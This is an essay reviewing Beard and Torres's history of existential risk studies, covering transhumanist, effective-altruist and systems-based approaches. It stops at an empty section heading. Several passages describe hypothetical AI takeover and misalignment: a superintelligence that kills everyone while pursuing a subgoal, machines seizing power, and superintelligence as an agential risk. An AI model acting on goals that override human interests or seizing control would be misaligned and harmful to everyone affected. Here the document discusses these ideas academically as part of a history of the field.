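# Beard and Torres's "Ripples on the Great Sea of Life": A History of Existential Risk Studies

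## What is "Ripples on the Great Sea of Life", and what does it mean by a wave?

Existential Risk Studies (ERS) is the academic study of human extinction and other disasters that could permanently ruin humanity's future. Its researchers study nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, climate change and artificial intelligence, among other dangers, and they cluster at a few wealthy universities in Britain, the United States and Scandinavia. *Ripples on the great sea of life*, a short history of the field by two of its researchers (Beard and Torres, 2020), argues that ERS had emerged only in the previous two decades and had already seen three "waves". The first grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The second came with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good,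 and with longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The third arose from the field's contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy.

### Two versions of one paper

S. J. Beard, a philosopher, held a research post at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and had come to the subject almost by accident. In *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, Hear This Idea's write-up of a podcast interview, Beard recalls taking a postdoctoral job in population ethics at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and finding people there who had made philosophy useful. Torres, also a philosopher, had already written two books on existential risk, *The End* (2016) and *Morality, Foresight and Human Flourishing* (2017). Torres is credited on the 2020 paper as Phil Torres and now publishes as Émile P.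 Torres.

Beard and Torres first circulated *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* as a working paper in 2020, then revised it as the opening chapter of a 2024 anthology. The summaries of the two versions share a three-wave plan and much of their wording. In the 2020 abstract, Beard and Torres say they want to give people in the field "a more reflective and critical understanding" of their work. In the 2024 introduction, they also hope to show that claims which look contradictory can be complementary views of one problem, so that the field stays coherent as new people join. The history is partly an attempt to reduce conflict within the field, which is relevant when they play down a disagreement.

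Beard and Torres limit the chapter to the years up to 2020, and the main text reads as if it was written that year. They give the world's population as 7.8 billion and put the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic gauge of how near the world is to destruction, at 100 seconds to midnight. The notes, however, cite an essay Torres wrote against longtermism in 2021 and Torres's 2023 book on the history of ideas about extinction. So the chapter is best read as a picture of the field in 2020 with some newer references.

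In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, the anthology's editors, Beard and Hobson (2024), emphasise AI more in their summary of the chapter than the chapter itself does. They describe the people who first drew the scattered worries together as transhumanists who feared uncontrolled advances in artificial intelligence. In the chapter, that fear extends to several technologies, including AI.

### The title and the starting date

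The title comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which lists the kinds of disaster from which people have learned to handle danger: earthquakes, the accidents at Chernobyl and Bhopal, two world wars, smallpox and AIDS. Bostrom granted that these were tragic for the people they struck. But he called even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" for humankind as a whole, because they had not much changed the total of human suffering or happiness, or determined the long-term fate of the species.

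Torres later attacked this way of thinking in print, but in their joint paper Beard and Torres borrow Bostrom's image and ask how people who have known only ripples could understand a tidal wave, let alone stop one. Their later paraphrase of the passage is a little harsher than the original because it counts famines and genocides among the ripples. Bostrom names neither in his list, although he includes the Second World War, which brought both.

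The remark draws on Bostrom's way of sorting risks by scope, meaning how many people are in danger, and by intensity, meaning how badly each would suffer. Victims can recover from an "endurable" harm or learn to live with it, while a "terminal" harm kills them or permanently cripples their prospects.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
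| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is thus both global and terminal. Formally, it is a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The harm must be permanent, so a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. The third dimension is probability, by which Bostrom means the best estimate people can make at the time. The first atomic explosion therefore counts as an existential risk, because some of the bomb's builders had worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

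The paper began as a talk at a gathering of Foresight, a nanotechnology organisation. Bostrom, then at Yale, published it in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002 and announced it in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* as a "beefed-up version" of the talk.

Beard and Torres nonetheless date the field from it, for two reasons. Bostrom treated together threats that earlier writers had mostly taken up one at a time. He also broadened the concern from extinction or the collapse of civilisation to anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its potential, including a future in which people survive but stagnate.

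The second reason is the better one, because the focus on lost potential was new and breadth alone was not. Beard and Torres themselves report that Isaac Asimov surveyed a whole range of catastrophes in a 1979 book, and that the philosopher John Leslie did much the same in *The End of the World* (1996). They concede in a note that the philosopher Derek Parfit and the astronomer Carl Sagan had already stressed what future generations would lose through extinction, but both considered only extinction. The choice of date still depends on which history is being written. A historian of ideas will start with a definition, while *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) follows the people who tried to avert such threats and goes back seventy-five years.

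### What makes a wave

Beard and Torres use "wave" to mean a research paradigm in the sense used by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, which is a set of concepts and practices. They distinguish waves by how researchers define key terms, what values motivate their work, how they classify risks, and what methods they use. Two colleagues can differ on all four. One may count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, while the other counts only extinction or collapse. Both may think extinction terrible, but one because future people would never live and the other because living people would die. They may also classify risks differently or disagree about whether numerical probabilities are useful.

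Beard and Torres claim only that grouping the field's history into waves tells "an interesting and useful story" about how it developed. They write that the waves are not social groups or schools, that many scholars have moved from one to another without noticing any great change of mind, and that no wave has replaced the one before it.

This is a loose use of Kuhn, for whom a new paradigm normally replaces the old one. "Wave" is probably the better word, since waves can overlap. For example, Beard and Torres count the astronomer Martin Rees among the field's forerunners for a book published in 2003, a year after the field's official birth, and Beard himself moved from Bostrom's institute to the centre in Cambridge where much of the third wave took shape. Beard and Torres do not quite settle how compatible the waves are. They say in the introduction that the rival claims can be complementary,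 but in the conclusion they call longtermism and the third wave's systems approach "in many ways incompatible", though they think both have something to teach.

Beard and Torres also acknowledge that they are "squarely within the most recent paradigm", the third. They present the limits of each earlier approach as leading to their own, starting well before their account of the first wave.

### Before the field: writers and scientists

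Stories of the world's end are very old. The Mesopotamian flood myth may be the first story that anyone wrote down. But in such stories somebody survives, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or in the next turn of a cosmic cycle. Beard and Torres are after a narrower idea, of an end that is total and irreversible and that comes about through the laws of nature. Drawing on the historian Thomas Moynihan, they give four reasons why this idea came late:

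1. Most scientists denied that any species could die out until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that huge bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons.
2. Until Darwin, scholars tended to set human beings apart from the rest of nature, so the fate of other animals seemed to have little bearing on ours.
3. Religion had a near monopoly on accounts of how the human story ends.
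4. Until the second half of the twentieth century scientists agreed on no mechanism that could kill everyone, apart from the second law of thermodynamics, by which the universe slowly runs down.

These reasons apply better to scientists than to writers, who were imagining human extinction before Darwin. In 1805 Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville published a novel in which infertility empties the Earth. Lord Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816), probably a response to the after-effects of the Tambora eruption, describes the planet becoming lifeless, and in Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) most of the deaths are from a plague. Byron also wondered whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. (The summary at the start of the 2024 chapter dates the first such thoughts to the "latter 19th century", which is inconsistent with the rest of the chapter.) After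 physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics in the 1850s, the cold death of the sun became a theme, most famously in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895). Wells also wrote essays on human extinction and argued that the future could be studied scientifically.

AI is one of many threats in the prehistory of existential risk studies, where it appears early but only at the margins. Beard and Torres credit Samuel Butler's 1863 essay "Darwin Among the Machines" with the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines. In a note, they name Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) as the first in which machines cause human extinction because their values do not match ours. In the story, though, the robots guard people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do, which is closer to Bostrom's lost potential than to extinction. Beard and Torres mention a 1966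 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, on machines clever enough to design better machines, only in a footnote, as evidence that scientists had identified a threat from AI before the field existed.

Beard and Torres think that fiction turned attention to the long-term future and drew many later scholars to the subject, but they give fiction little weight as evidence. A novelist needs a gripping catastrophe, while the most likely one may be dull, a problem Bostrom called "good-story bias".

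Scientists took over the warnings from 1945. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that year and introduced its Doomsday Clock in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", chiefly through radioactive fallout. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists worked to reduce the role of nuclear arms. Environmental warnings followed in Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, on pesticides, Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome.

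The idea of nuclear winter was persuasive partly because of research on the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sunlight. Soot from burning cities might have the same effect. Sagan and four other scientists modelled this in a 1983 paper in *Science*, and Sagan deliberately publicised the result before the paper came out, in a cover story for *Parade* magazine. The discovery of the Chicxulub crater in 1990 persuaded most scientists that global catastrophes had happened. In 2003 Rees brought these and newer threats together in one book and gave civilisation perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the century. Beard and Torres think that number has little scientific value, but they acknowledge that it got people's attention.

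### The approach the field inherited

The new field took over a method from these scientists that Beard and Torres call the etiological approach, after the medical word for the study of causes. A researcher sorts risks by their main direct cause and then traces the chain of events from that cause to catastrophe. For example, nuclear war starts firestorms, the fires lift soot into the stratosphere, the soot blocks the sun, harvests fail and people starve. Anyone who knows the chain can look for the best place to break it.

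The label fits much of the early work. In 2002, Bostrom sorted risks first by outcome, but he listed those under sudden extinction by cause, including nanotechnology, nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence, engineered germs and asteroids. The 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, has separate parts for risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts.

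This works well for some dangers. An asteroid is a single object on a predictable path, and Bostrom thought a nuclear-armed rocket would have a good chance of diverting it if astronomers saw it in time. Beard and Torres object that the method only works for disasters with one or very few causal pathways, each simple enough to model. Most human problems are messier, and people have a poor record of engineering neat solutions to them.

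Beard and Torres also object that the method leaves out vulnerability and exposure. In disaster research, a hazard is what threatens us, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard harm us, and exposure is what brings the two together. The concerned scientists concentrated on hazards. They often opposed measures that would have made people less vulnerable or less exposed, such as civil defence, famine relief or geoengineering, partly because they doubted these would work. They also feared moral hazard, since a government that expects its citizens to survive a nuclear war may be readier to risk one. Beard and Torres respect this as a position for a campaigner, but they think it is too narrow for anyone who has to assess and manage the risk.

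Their criticism is fair to the nuclear-winter research but less fair to the prehistory as a whole. They themselves describe *The Limits to Growth* as containing the first global systems models, in which population, consumption, pollution and technology interact over decades rather than forming a simple chain from one shock to one disaster. Even Bostrom's entry on nanotechnology is largely about states that arm against each other and then have reason to strike first. Much of the danger therefore comes from their rivalry, and only part of it from the device.

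## How did transhumanism and then effective altruism shape the field, and why did both lead to AI?

Like the scientists before them, first-wave researchers traced each disaster back to its cause, but they considered the loss of humanity's potential worse than the deaths themselves.

Beard and Torres derive this from two moral views. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the most total well-being, so extra happy lives count as a gain. Not all utilitarians accept it. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy ...". Transhumanism adds the hope that future lives could also be better, since "posthumans" might live far longer, think far better and feel things we have no words for.

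The argument here depends on both total utilitarianism and transhumanism. A total utilitarian who expected people to stay much as they are would dread extinction but have less reason to call stagnation a catastrophe. Transhumanists would have little reason to care how many posthumans there could be if they gave no weight to extra lives.

The future could contain a great many people. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10¹⁰ biological people, the supercluster would hold 10²³. He also considered what would happen if our descendants instead built computers around each star to simulate human minds. He estimated that the computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that each mind would require 10¹⁷. That makes 10²⁵ simulated minds per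 star and 10³⁸ in all, so each century of delay in settling the supercluster would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives.

Beard and Torres also use a larger number, 10⁴⁶, from the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, and later write as if creating that many people might be the field's aim. But the number is a rate, the lives lost per century of delay. Bostrom preferred not to rely on it because it assumes people could use all the supercluster's wasted energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

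Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades is a tiny fraction of that. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to their wiki entry *astronomical waste*, effective altruists now usually use his title to mean the value lost by never settling space, whereas he meant the value lost by settling it late.

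### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes by outcome. Machine intelligence is a danger in three of them.

| Class | What happens | Some of Bostrom's examples | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Nanotechnology, nuclear war, engineered germs | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone |
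| Crunch | People survive but can never become posthuman | Exhausted resources, a stagnant world government | None listed |
| Shriek | Posthumans achieve only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | A repressive world regime | A flawed superintelligence takes over, or a small group controls the first one |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Competition that leaves no room for play | Machine minds copy themselves and speed up the competition |

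Bostrom's classification depends on transhumanism, since only a bang makes sense without the idea of posthumanity. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in *Wired* that people give up developing the most dangerous technologies. Bostrom, however, lists "technological arrest" as a crunch, so by his definition giving up advanced technology for good would itself be an existential disaster, though anyone who doesn't share the transhumanist hope has little reason to agree.

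Shrieks raise a further problem because people must decide what is desirable before they can identify one. Bostrom leaves open whether a desirable future must include most of the people now alive. If it must, a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years' time would count as a shriek, because it would come too late for almost all of them.

He recommends a rule of thumb called Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. A freak physical event could wipe us out at any moment whatever we do, so under maximin we should assume the end is near and enjoy the time left.

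### AI as remedy and threat

Transhumanists needed powerful technologies to reach their goals, and many of the same technologies could kill everyone. Their greatest hopes were for superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any person. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky looked forward to a "Singularity", in which machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition. Bostrom thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between the first self-replicating nanomachines and a defence against them. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later anyway.

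In his now-famous example of those dangers, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The programmers had mistakenly made a subgoal, solving the problem, into a supergoal, the machine's ultimate purpose.

*Creating Friendly AI* (2001), by Yudkowsky, describes the same scenario with the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as the problem. The entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* on the web forum LessWrong suggests that the idea may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Yudkowsky called the error "subgoal stomp", because the machine pursues a subgoal in a way that defeats the goal it was meant to serve. He saw two main ways this could happen. The machine might not look far enough ahead to notice the harm, or its builders might make the proof its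 supergoal and leave out their reasons for wanting one, including the need for someone to receive it.

Yudkowsky was not very worried about either. He thought that a machine able to dismantle the solar system would be clever enough to see the harm, that smaller mistakes would show up first in the laboratory, and that only reckless builders would make the proof a supergoal. He worried more about machines that had no regard for people, since extra computing power helps with almost any goal and human bodies are made of usable matter. Beard and Torres take the label from this text without mentioning how confident he was, although they note that he has disavowed everything he wrote up to 2002.

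AI was not yet the field's main worry. Bostrom tentatively ranked his bangs by probability and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. But AI was unusual in being both a major threat and a remedy for other threats, so a transhumanist could not simply hope that nobody would build it.

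### The doomsday argument

Beard and Torres also associate the first wave with anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist at a particular time and place. The best-known example is the doomsday argument, which John Leslie defended at length in his 1996 book. The usual analogy, as in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, involves two urns of numbered balls, one with ten balls and the other with far more. If you draw ball number 7 from one urn, it is probably the small one.

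You can think of yourself as a random draw from all the people who will ever live. Beard and Torres put the number born so far at 60 to 100 billion and compare two possible totals, 200 billion and 100 trillion. The chance of having your particular place in the birth order is 1 in 200 billion for the smaller total and 1 in 100 trillion for the larger, so your place is 500 times more likely if the total is small. If you had given the small total a probability of 1% and the large one 99%, the odds on the small total would rise from 1:99 to 500:99, a probability of about 83%.

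The shift comes entirely from the fact that when the total number of places in human history is smaller, each place is a larger share of it. Beard and Torres instead say that we are more likely to be near the middle of human history than at either end, which is not quite right, because a random draw is as likely to land on one place as on any other.

One reply is the self-indication assumption, the idea that you are more likely to exist if more people exist. The physicist Ken Olum sets it out in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. Before considering your place in the birth order, you multiply each future's probability by the number of people in it. This favours the large total by a factor of 500. Your early place then favours the small total by the same factor, so the two cancel and the probability returns to 1%.

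The drawback of this assumption is that it makes your mere existence strong evidence for a crowded universe. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* rejects the assumption and concludes that opponents of the doomsday argument need another objection. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, reformulates the argument so that the assumption doesn't affect the forecast for our own species. He estimates a 0.2% risk of global catastrophe per year, or about 18% over a century.

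Beard and Torres quote Bostrom's 1999 remark that the doomsday argument is "alive and kicking". This is misleading, because in the 2002 paper from which they date the field, Bostrom wrote that the argument might be sound in theory but that applying it to our situation would be a mistake. He had more faith in reasoning from the absence of visible aliens. On this reasoning, some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely improbable, and we may not have passed it yet. Finding traces of life that arose independently on another planet would be bad news, because it would make it more likely that the improbable step is still ahead of us.

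### Effective altruism and the choice of AI

The second wave had no built-in commitment to transhumanism. Effective altruists began mostly with global poverty, persuaded by the philosopher Peter Singer that we have as strong a duty to help a person 10,000 miles away as one drowning in front of us. Some then asked whether other causes might do more good, and added factory farming and the far future. If everyone counts equally and most people who will ever live are not yet born, the greatest opportunities to do good may lie in the far future.

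Effective altruists compare causes by asking how neglected, tractable and important each problem is, which Beard and Torres call the NTI framework. They want to find where extra money or work would achieve the most, so an enormous problem can score badly if thousands of experts already work on it or if nobody knows how to make progress.

Beard and Torres think the long-term future does well on all three criteria. Few people study it, earlier research had already suggested ways to reduce particular risks, and letting humanity die out seems wrong under every mainstream moral theory, though more seriously wrong under some than others. Effective altruists considered "broad" measures, such as improving education, science and politics, as well as measures against specific dangers.

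The second wave came to AI because many longtermists prioritized the control problem, which is how to build a superintelligent machine that acts in line with human values. Researchers now usually call this alignment. According to Beard and Torres, these longtermists thought extra resources would achieve the most there because the problem was tractable and much more neglected than nuclear security or climate change, not necessarily because AI was the most likely cause of catastrophe. Pandemics and other biological risks gained attention for a similar reason.

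Beard and Torres cite no survey or grant records to show that neglectedness drew the field to AI, and it is probably only part of the explanation. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute considered superintelligence one of the biggest risks as well as a neglected one. A neglected problem deserves little attention unless it is also fairly likely to do harm. Neglectedness also becomes a weaker reason to work on a problem as more researchers take it up.

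Effective altruism also brought money to the field. By Beard and Torres's account, effective altruists supported the existing Future of Humanity Institute and Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and the Centre for Human Compatible AI in 2016. They also supported policy organisations: the Centre for Security and Emerging Technologies, the Centre of Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Beard and Torres give particular attention to the Global Priorities Institute, established at Oxford in 2018 under the philosopher Hilary Greaves to study how best to do good. Beard and Torres give no sums, but they say some critics may have kept quiet for fear that speaking out would send the money elsewhere.

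### Expected value and the new definitions

Effective altruists usually judge an action with uncertain outcomes by its expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. They treat the probabilities as degrees of belief, which people can assign on very little evidence and revise as they learn more. Beard and Torres add that a Bayesian, someone who treats probabilities this way, should never give an outcome a probability of zero, because no evidence could then change it.

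Beard and Torres contrast this respect for evidence with the pure reasoning of the doomsday argument. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because the doomsday argument is itself a Bayesian calculation.

The most striking use of expected value comes from Bostrom's answers to common questions on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Existential Risk* website. He starts from an estimate of 10⁵⁴ years of conscious life in future computers and gives it only a 1% chance of being right. He then imagines lowering existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰:

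10⁵⁴ life-years × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² life-years

At a hundred years per life, that is 10³⁰ lives. The website's figure, "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", is 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion.

A more modest calculation on the same page is wrong in the other direction. A population of a billion on Earth for a billion years makes 10¹⁶ lives, so cutting risk by one millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, should be worth 100 million lives, but the page gives at least ten billion. Neither error ruins the argument, because the correct answers are still very large. But Beard and Torres, who complain that effective altruists repeat such claims uncritically, reproduce the first figure without correcting it.

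Expected value also led to a new definition of existential catastrophe. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed that it is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose a totalitarian state takes over the world and has a 90% chance of lasting forever. If it happens to collapse after a century, there was no existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because humanity did not permanently lose its potential. The takeover still counts as one under the newer definition, because it shrank humanity's prospects when it happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called an event that causes a large gain in expected value an "existential hope". Beard and Torres's examples include a superintelligence that shares human values.

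If a future can have negative value, extinction is no longer the worst possibility. Some effective altruists, notably at the Foundational Research Institute, gave priority to s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than anything yet seen on Earth. Beard and Torres present this as a gap in Bostrom's scheme, since posthumans could fill the universe with misery and still seem to satisfy Maxipok. That is a little unfair to Bostrom, who could call a universe with more suffering than happiness a shriek, since it is hardly desirable. A better criticism is that Maxipok treats all existential disasters alike, though an empty universe would be far better than one full of torment.

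### Objections and replies

The thought experiment Pascal's mugging shows what can go wrong with calculations like Bostrom's. A stranger demands your wallet and promises to create 10³⁰ happy lives in return. You are almost certain this is a lie, but if you allow one chance in 10²⁰ that it is true, the expected gain is ten billion lives, so by this reasoning you should hand over the wallet. If you are more sceptical, the stranger can promise more lives.

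Longtermists reply that the risks they care about are not tiny. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, a guide for people choosing a career, argues that a 1-in-10-million chance of extinction in the next fifty years must be too low, because natural hazards alone pose a greater risk. The Future of Humanity Institute described estimates of 10–20% for the century as typical, though subjective. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the danger is fanciful, but it only partly answers the mugging, because the relevant probability is that one donation or career will make the difference. That probability can be tiny even when the danger is large. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, is more careful than Bostrom, writing only that tiny reductions in risk could "plausibly" have very high expected value.

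Other critics reject the moral outlook. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan wrote in 2015 that effective altruism demands "impersonal, ruthless decision-making" and would force us to rethink kindness, dignity and responsibility. She doubted that ordinary morality should give way to these demands. Beard and Torres add that few people share the values of either wave, which makes it harder for researchers to work with those who don't.

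The Future of Humanity Institute replied that Maxipok is not an absolute principle, that the argument for it supports only morally permissible methods, and that perhaps we should also help people alive today. Bostrom had argued that the case for Maxipok does not depend on utilitarianism. He said that someone who values friendship, character or beauty can accept it, as long as they do not think a good life matters less because it comes later or because many other people are living well too. He thought even these conditions could be relaxed somewhat.

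Bostrom made a weaker claim for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. On their view, preventing sudden extinction would be very important but not overwhelmingly so, because six billion people would lose an average of perhaps forty years each. He then argued that the stakes could still be astronomical on this view, because there is a small chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy a settled universe. This argument brings back the transhumanist hopes that critics had rejected. It also gives people with this view a reason to speed up technology, even if doing so is somewhat less safe.

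Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, accepts the longtermists' values but objects that a higher risk of extinction need not make it more valuable to cut that risk by a given fraction. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value and that the risk of extinction in each century is r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is 1/r centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the expected gain is f × r × 1/r = f centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%, because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but also shortens the expected future.

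The value becomes astronomical if the danger is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing, an idea that Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. By his formula, if a 20% risk per century lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, the same cut of a tenth is worth about 160 centuries. If the high risk lasts fifty centuries instead, the value falls back to about a tenth of a century. A superintelligence of the kind Bostrom hoped for in 2002 might end the danger early, so longtermists who expect such a superintelligence have another reason to concentrate on AI. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false.

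## What did the third wave change, and where did it leave AI risk?

Thorstad disputed the longtermists' arithmetic but kept their values. The researchers whom Beard and Torres place in the third wave questioned the values too. They also stopped sorting risks by their main cause and thought of the world as a complex system, whose parts react to one another, so that a small change can have a large effect. Positive feedback enlarges the change, as when a rumour leads a few customers to withdraw their money from a bank and the queue frightens the rest. Negative feedback reduces it, as when the central bank lends enough to end the panic.

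### From causes to systems

Beard and Torres cite as an early example a 2014 paper by Seth Baum, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Itsuki Handoh, an earth system modeller. Scholars at the Stockholm Resilience Centre had proposed "planetary boundaries", limits to how far people can safely change the Earth. Baum and Handoh asked what crossing such limits would do to people. The answer depends on humanity's resilience, its ability to adapt to changes in the global systems around it. If the change is too great, society may shift abruptly or irreversibly into another state, with far fewer people or none.

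Baum and Handoh's threshold is a range over which irreversible loss goes from nearly impossible to nearly certain. If, to use invented numbers, farming could adapt to losing 20% of the world's fresh water but not 50%, the threshold would run from 20% to 50%. A government could reduce the risk by saving water, or by breeding hardier crops to move the whole range upwards. Beard and Torres admit that researchers have applied the idea only informally.

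In 2018 Shahar Avin and five colleagues at Cambridge, among them an ecologist, a geneticist and Martin Rees, proposed a fuller scheme. They argued that a global catastrophe needs three things:

- **A critical system fails.** They list seven levels of system, from physical conditions such as temperature, through cells and bodies, up to the supply of food and security. Each level depends on those below it.
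- **The damage spreads worldwide.** It may travel through the air, through human networks such as trade, or by copying itself, as viruses and malware do.
- **People fail to prevent or contain it.** The fault may lie in individual biases, distrust between people, rigid institutions or poor coordination among them.

In the same year, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, scholars of disaster law and policy in Copenhagen, borrowed the terms hazard, vulnerability and exposure from disaster research. They wanted to draw attention to "boring apocalypses", in which no single spectacular event destroys us.

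Both schemes can describe a huge volcanic eruption that dims the sun for several years. Harvests fail, exporting countries keep their grain, and people in importing countries starve.

| Scheme | Part | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Avin and colleagues | Critical systems | Temperatures fall below what crops need, and the food supply fails |
| Avin and colleagues | Spread | Winds carry particles round the world, and trade carries the shortage |
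| Avin and colleagues | Failed prevention or containment | Governments hold small reserves and ban exports |
| Liu, Lauta and Maas | Hazard | The eruption |
| Liu, Lauta and Maas | Vulnerability | People depend on a few staple crops and store little food |
| Liu, Lauta and Maas | Exposure | The dimming reaches farmland on every continent |

Beard and Torres use the same example but call the worldwide crop failure the vulnerability. That doesn't fit the definition they quote from Liu, Lauta and Maas, for whom a vulnerability is a weakness in social, political, economic or legal systems. Crop failure results when a hazard acts on such a weakness. The distinction matters in practice because a government can correct a weakness years before any volcano erupts.

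A careful user of the older etiological approach could also recommend storing grain, since that would break the causal chain just before the famine. The newer schemes have the advantage of showing which measures work against several hazards at once. Asteroid impacts and burning cities would also put particles into the upper atmosphere, so the same grain would help after either. Liu, Lauta and Maas add that a fairly small shock can bring down a society that is already weak. They warn that preventing a nuclear war would achieve little if social strife or ecosystem collapse wiped us out a few decades later.

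### Harm to the living

The third wave's change in values is clearest in the work of Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and population campaigner who complained in 2019 that the field studied mostly "sexy" risks. These fit neatly into existing disciplines (Beard and Torres's examples include asteroids, pandemics and AI), strike suddenly and come from technology, which flatters human ingenuity. "Unsexy" risks cut across disciplines, build up slowly and come from everyday behaviour such as having children and earning a living. Kuhlemann's examples include soil erosion, overfishing, freshwater shortages, overpopulation and mass unemployment.

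This rests on a different account of why a catastrophe would be bad. Kuhlemann puts the harm to "living, breathing human beings" ahead of the value lost if future people never live. Suppose one disaster kills 99% of eight billion people and another kills everyone. If we count only the dead, the second is about 1% worse, because it kills 80 million more. Derek Parfit thought the gap between these two was far greater than the gap between losing 1% and losing 99%, because survivors might rebuild and continue human history. If we follow Kuhlemann, a likely disaster that would kill hundreds of millions can matter as much as a remote chance of extinction.

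Many third-wave researchers study global catastrophic risk, a broader category that includes disasters from which humanity could recover. One common definition sets the threshold at the death of about 10% of the world's population, or 780 million people in 2020. Definitions vary widely, and Beard and Torres concede that the third wave has been less precise about its terms than the second.

I would not lean too hard on Kuhlemann's two categories, because AI belongs in both.

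A machine that suddenly seized power would be a sexy risk in Kuhlemann's terms, but automation could also slowly cause mass unemployment, which is on her list of unsexy risks.

### Dangerous tools and dangerous people

Beard and Torres also discuss Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis of 2019 here, although they say it keeps the older focus on hazards. Bostrom argued that civilisation is in a "semi-anarchic default condition": states have limited power to police individuals, the world has limited power to govern states, and some people have destructive motives. He described several ways in which a new technology could then prove disastrous:

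- Individuals or small groups can very easily cause moderate harm ("very easy nukes"), or fairly easily cause extreme harm ("moderately easy bio-doom").
- Powerful states gain by attacking before anyone attacks them ("safe first strike").
- Many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up to ruin ("worse global warming").
- Researchers stumble on something that destroys civilisation by accident ("surprising strangelets", after a hypothetical form of matter).

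Beard and Torres complain that Bostrom names each vulnerability after an imagined technology. His labels support that complaint, but weak policing and weak global government are exactly what Liu, Lauta and Maas mean by vulnerabilities. Bostrom's hypothesis therefore fits the third wave better than Beard and Torres allow.

Torres had meanwhile turned from the tools to their users. "Agential risk" is Torres's term for the danger from any agent that could start an existential catastrophe with powerful enough technology, on purpose or by accident. The categories are apocalyptic terrorists, ecoterrorists and neo-Luddites, people who think it morally right to kill everyone, people with idiosyncratic motives, and superintelligent machines whose values conflict with ours. Governments can try to keep a terrorist away from a weapon, but a superintelligence is both the weapon and its user, so the main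 safeguard is to build it properly or not at all.

### What the third wave said about AI

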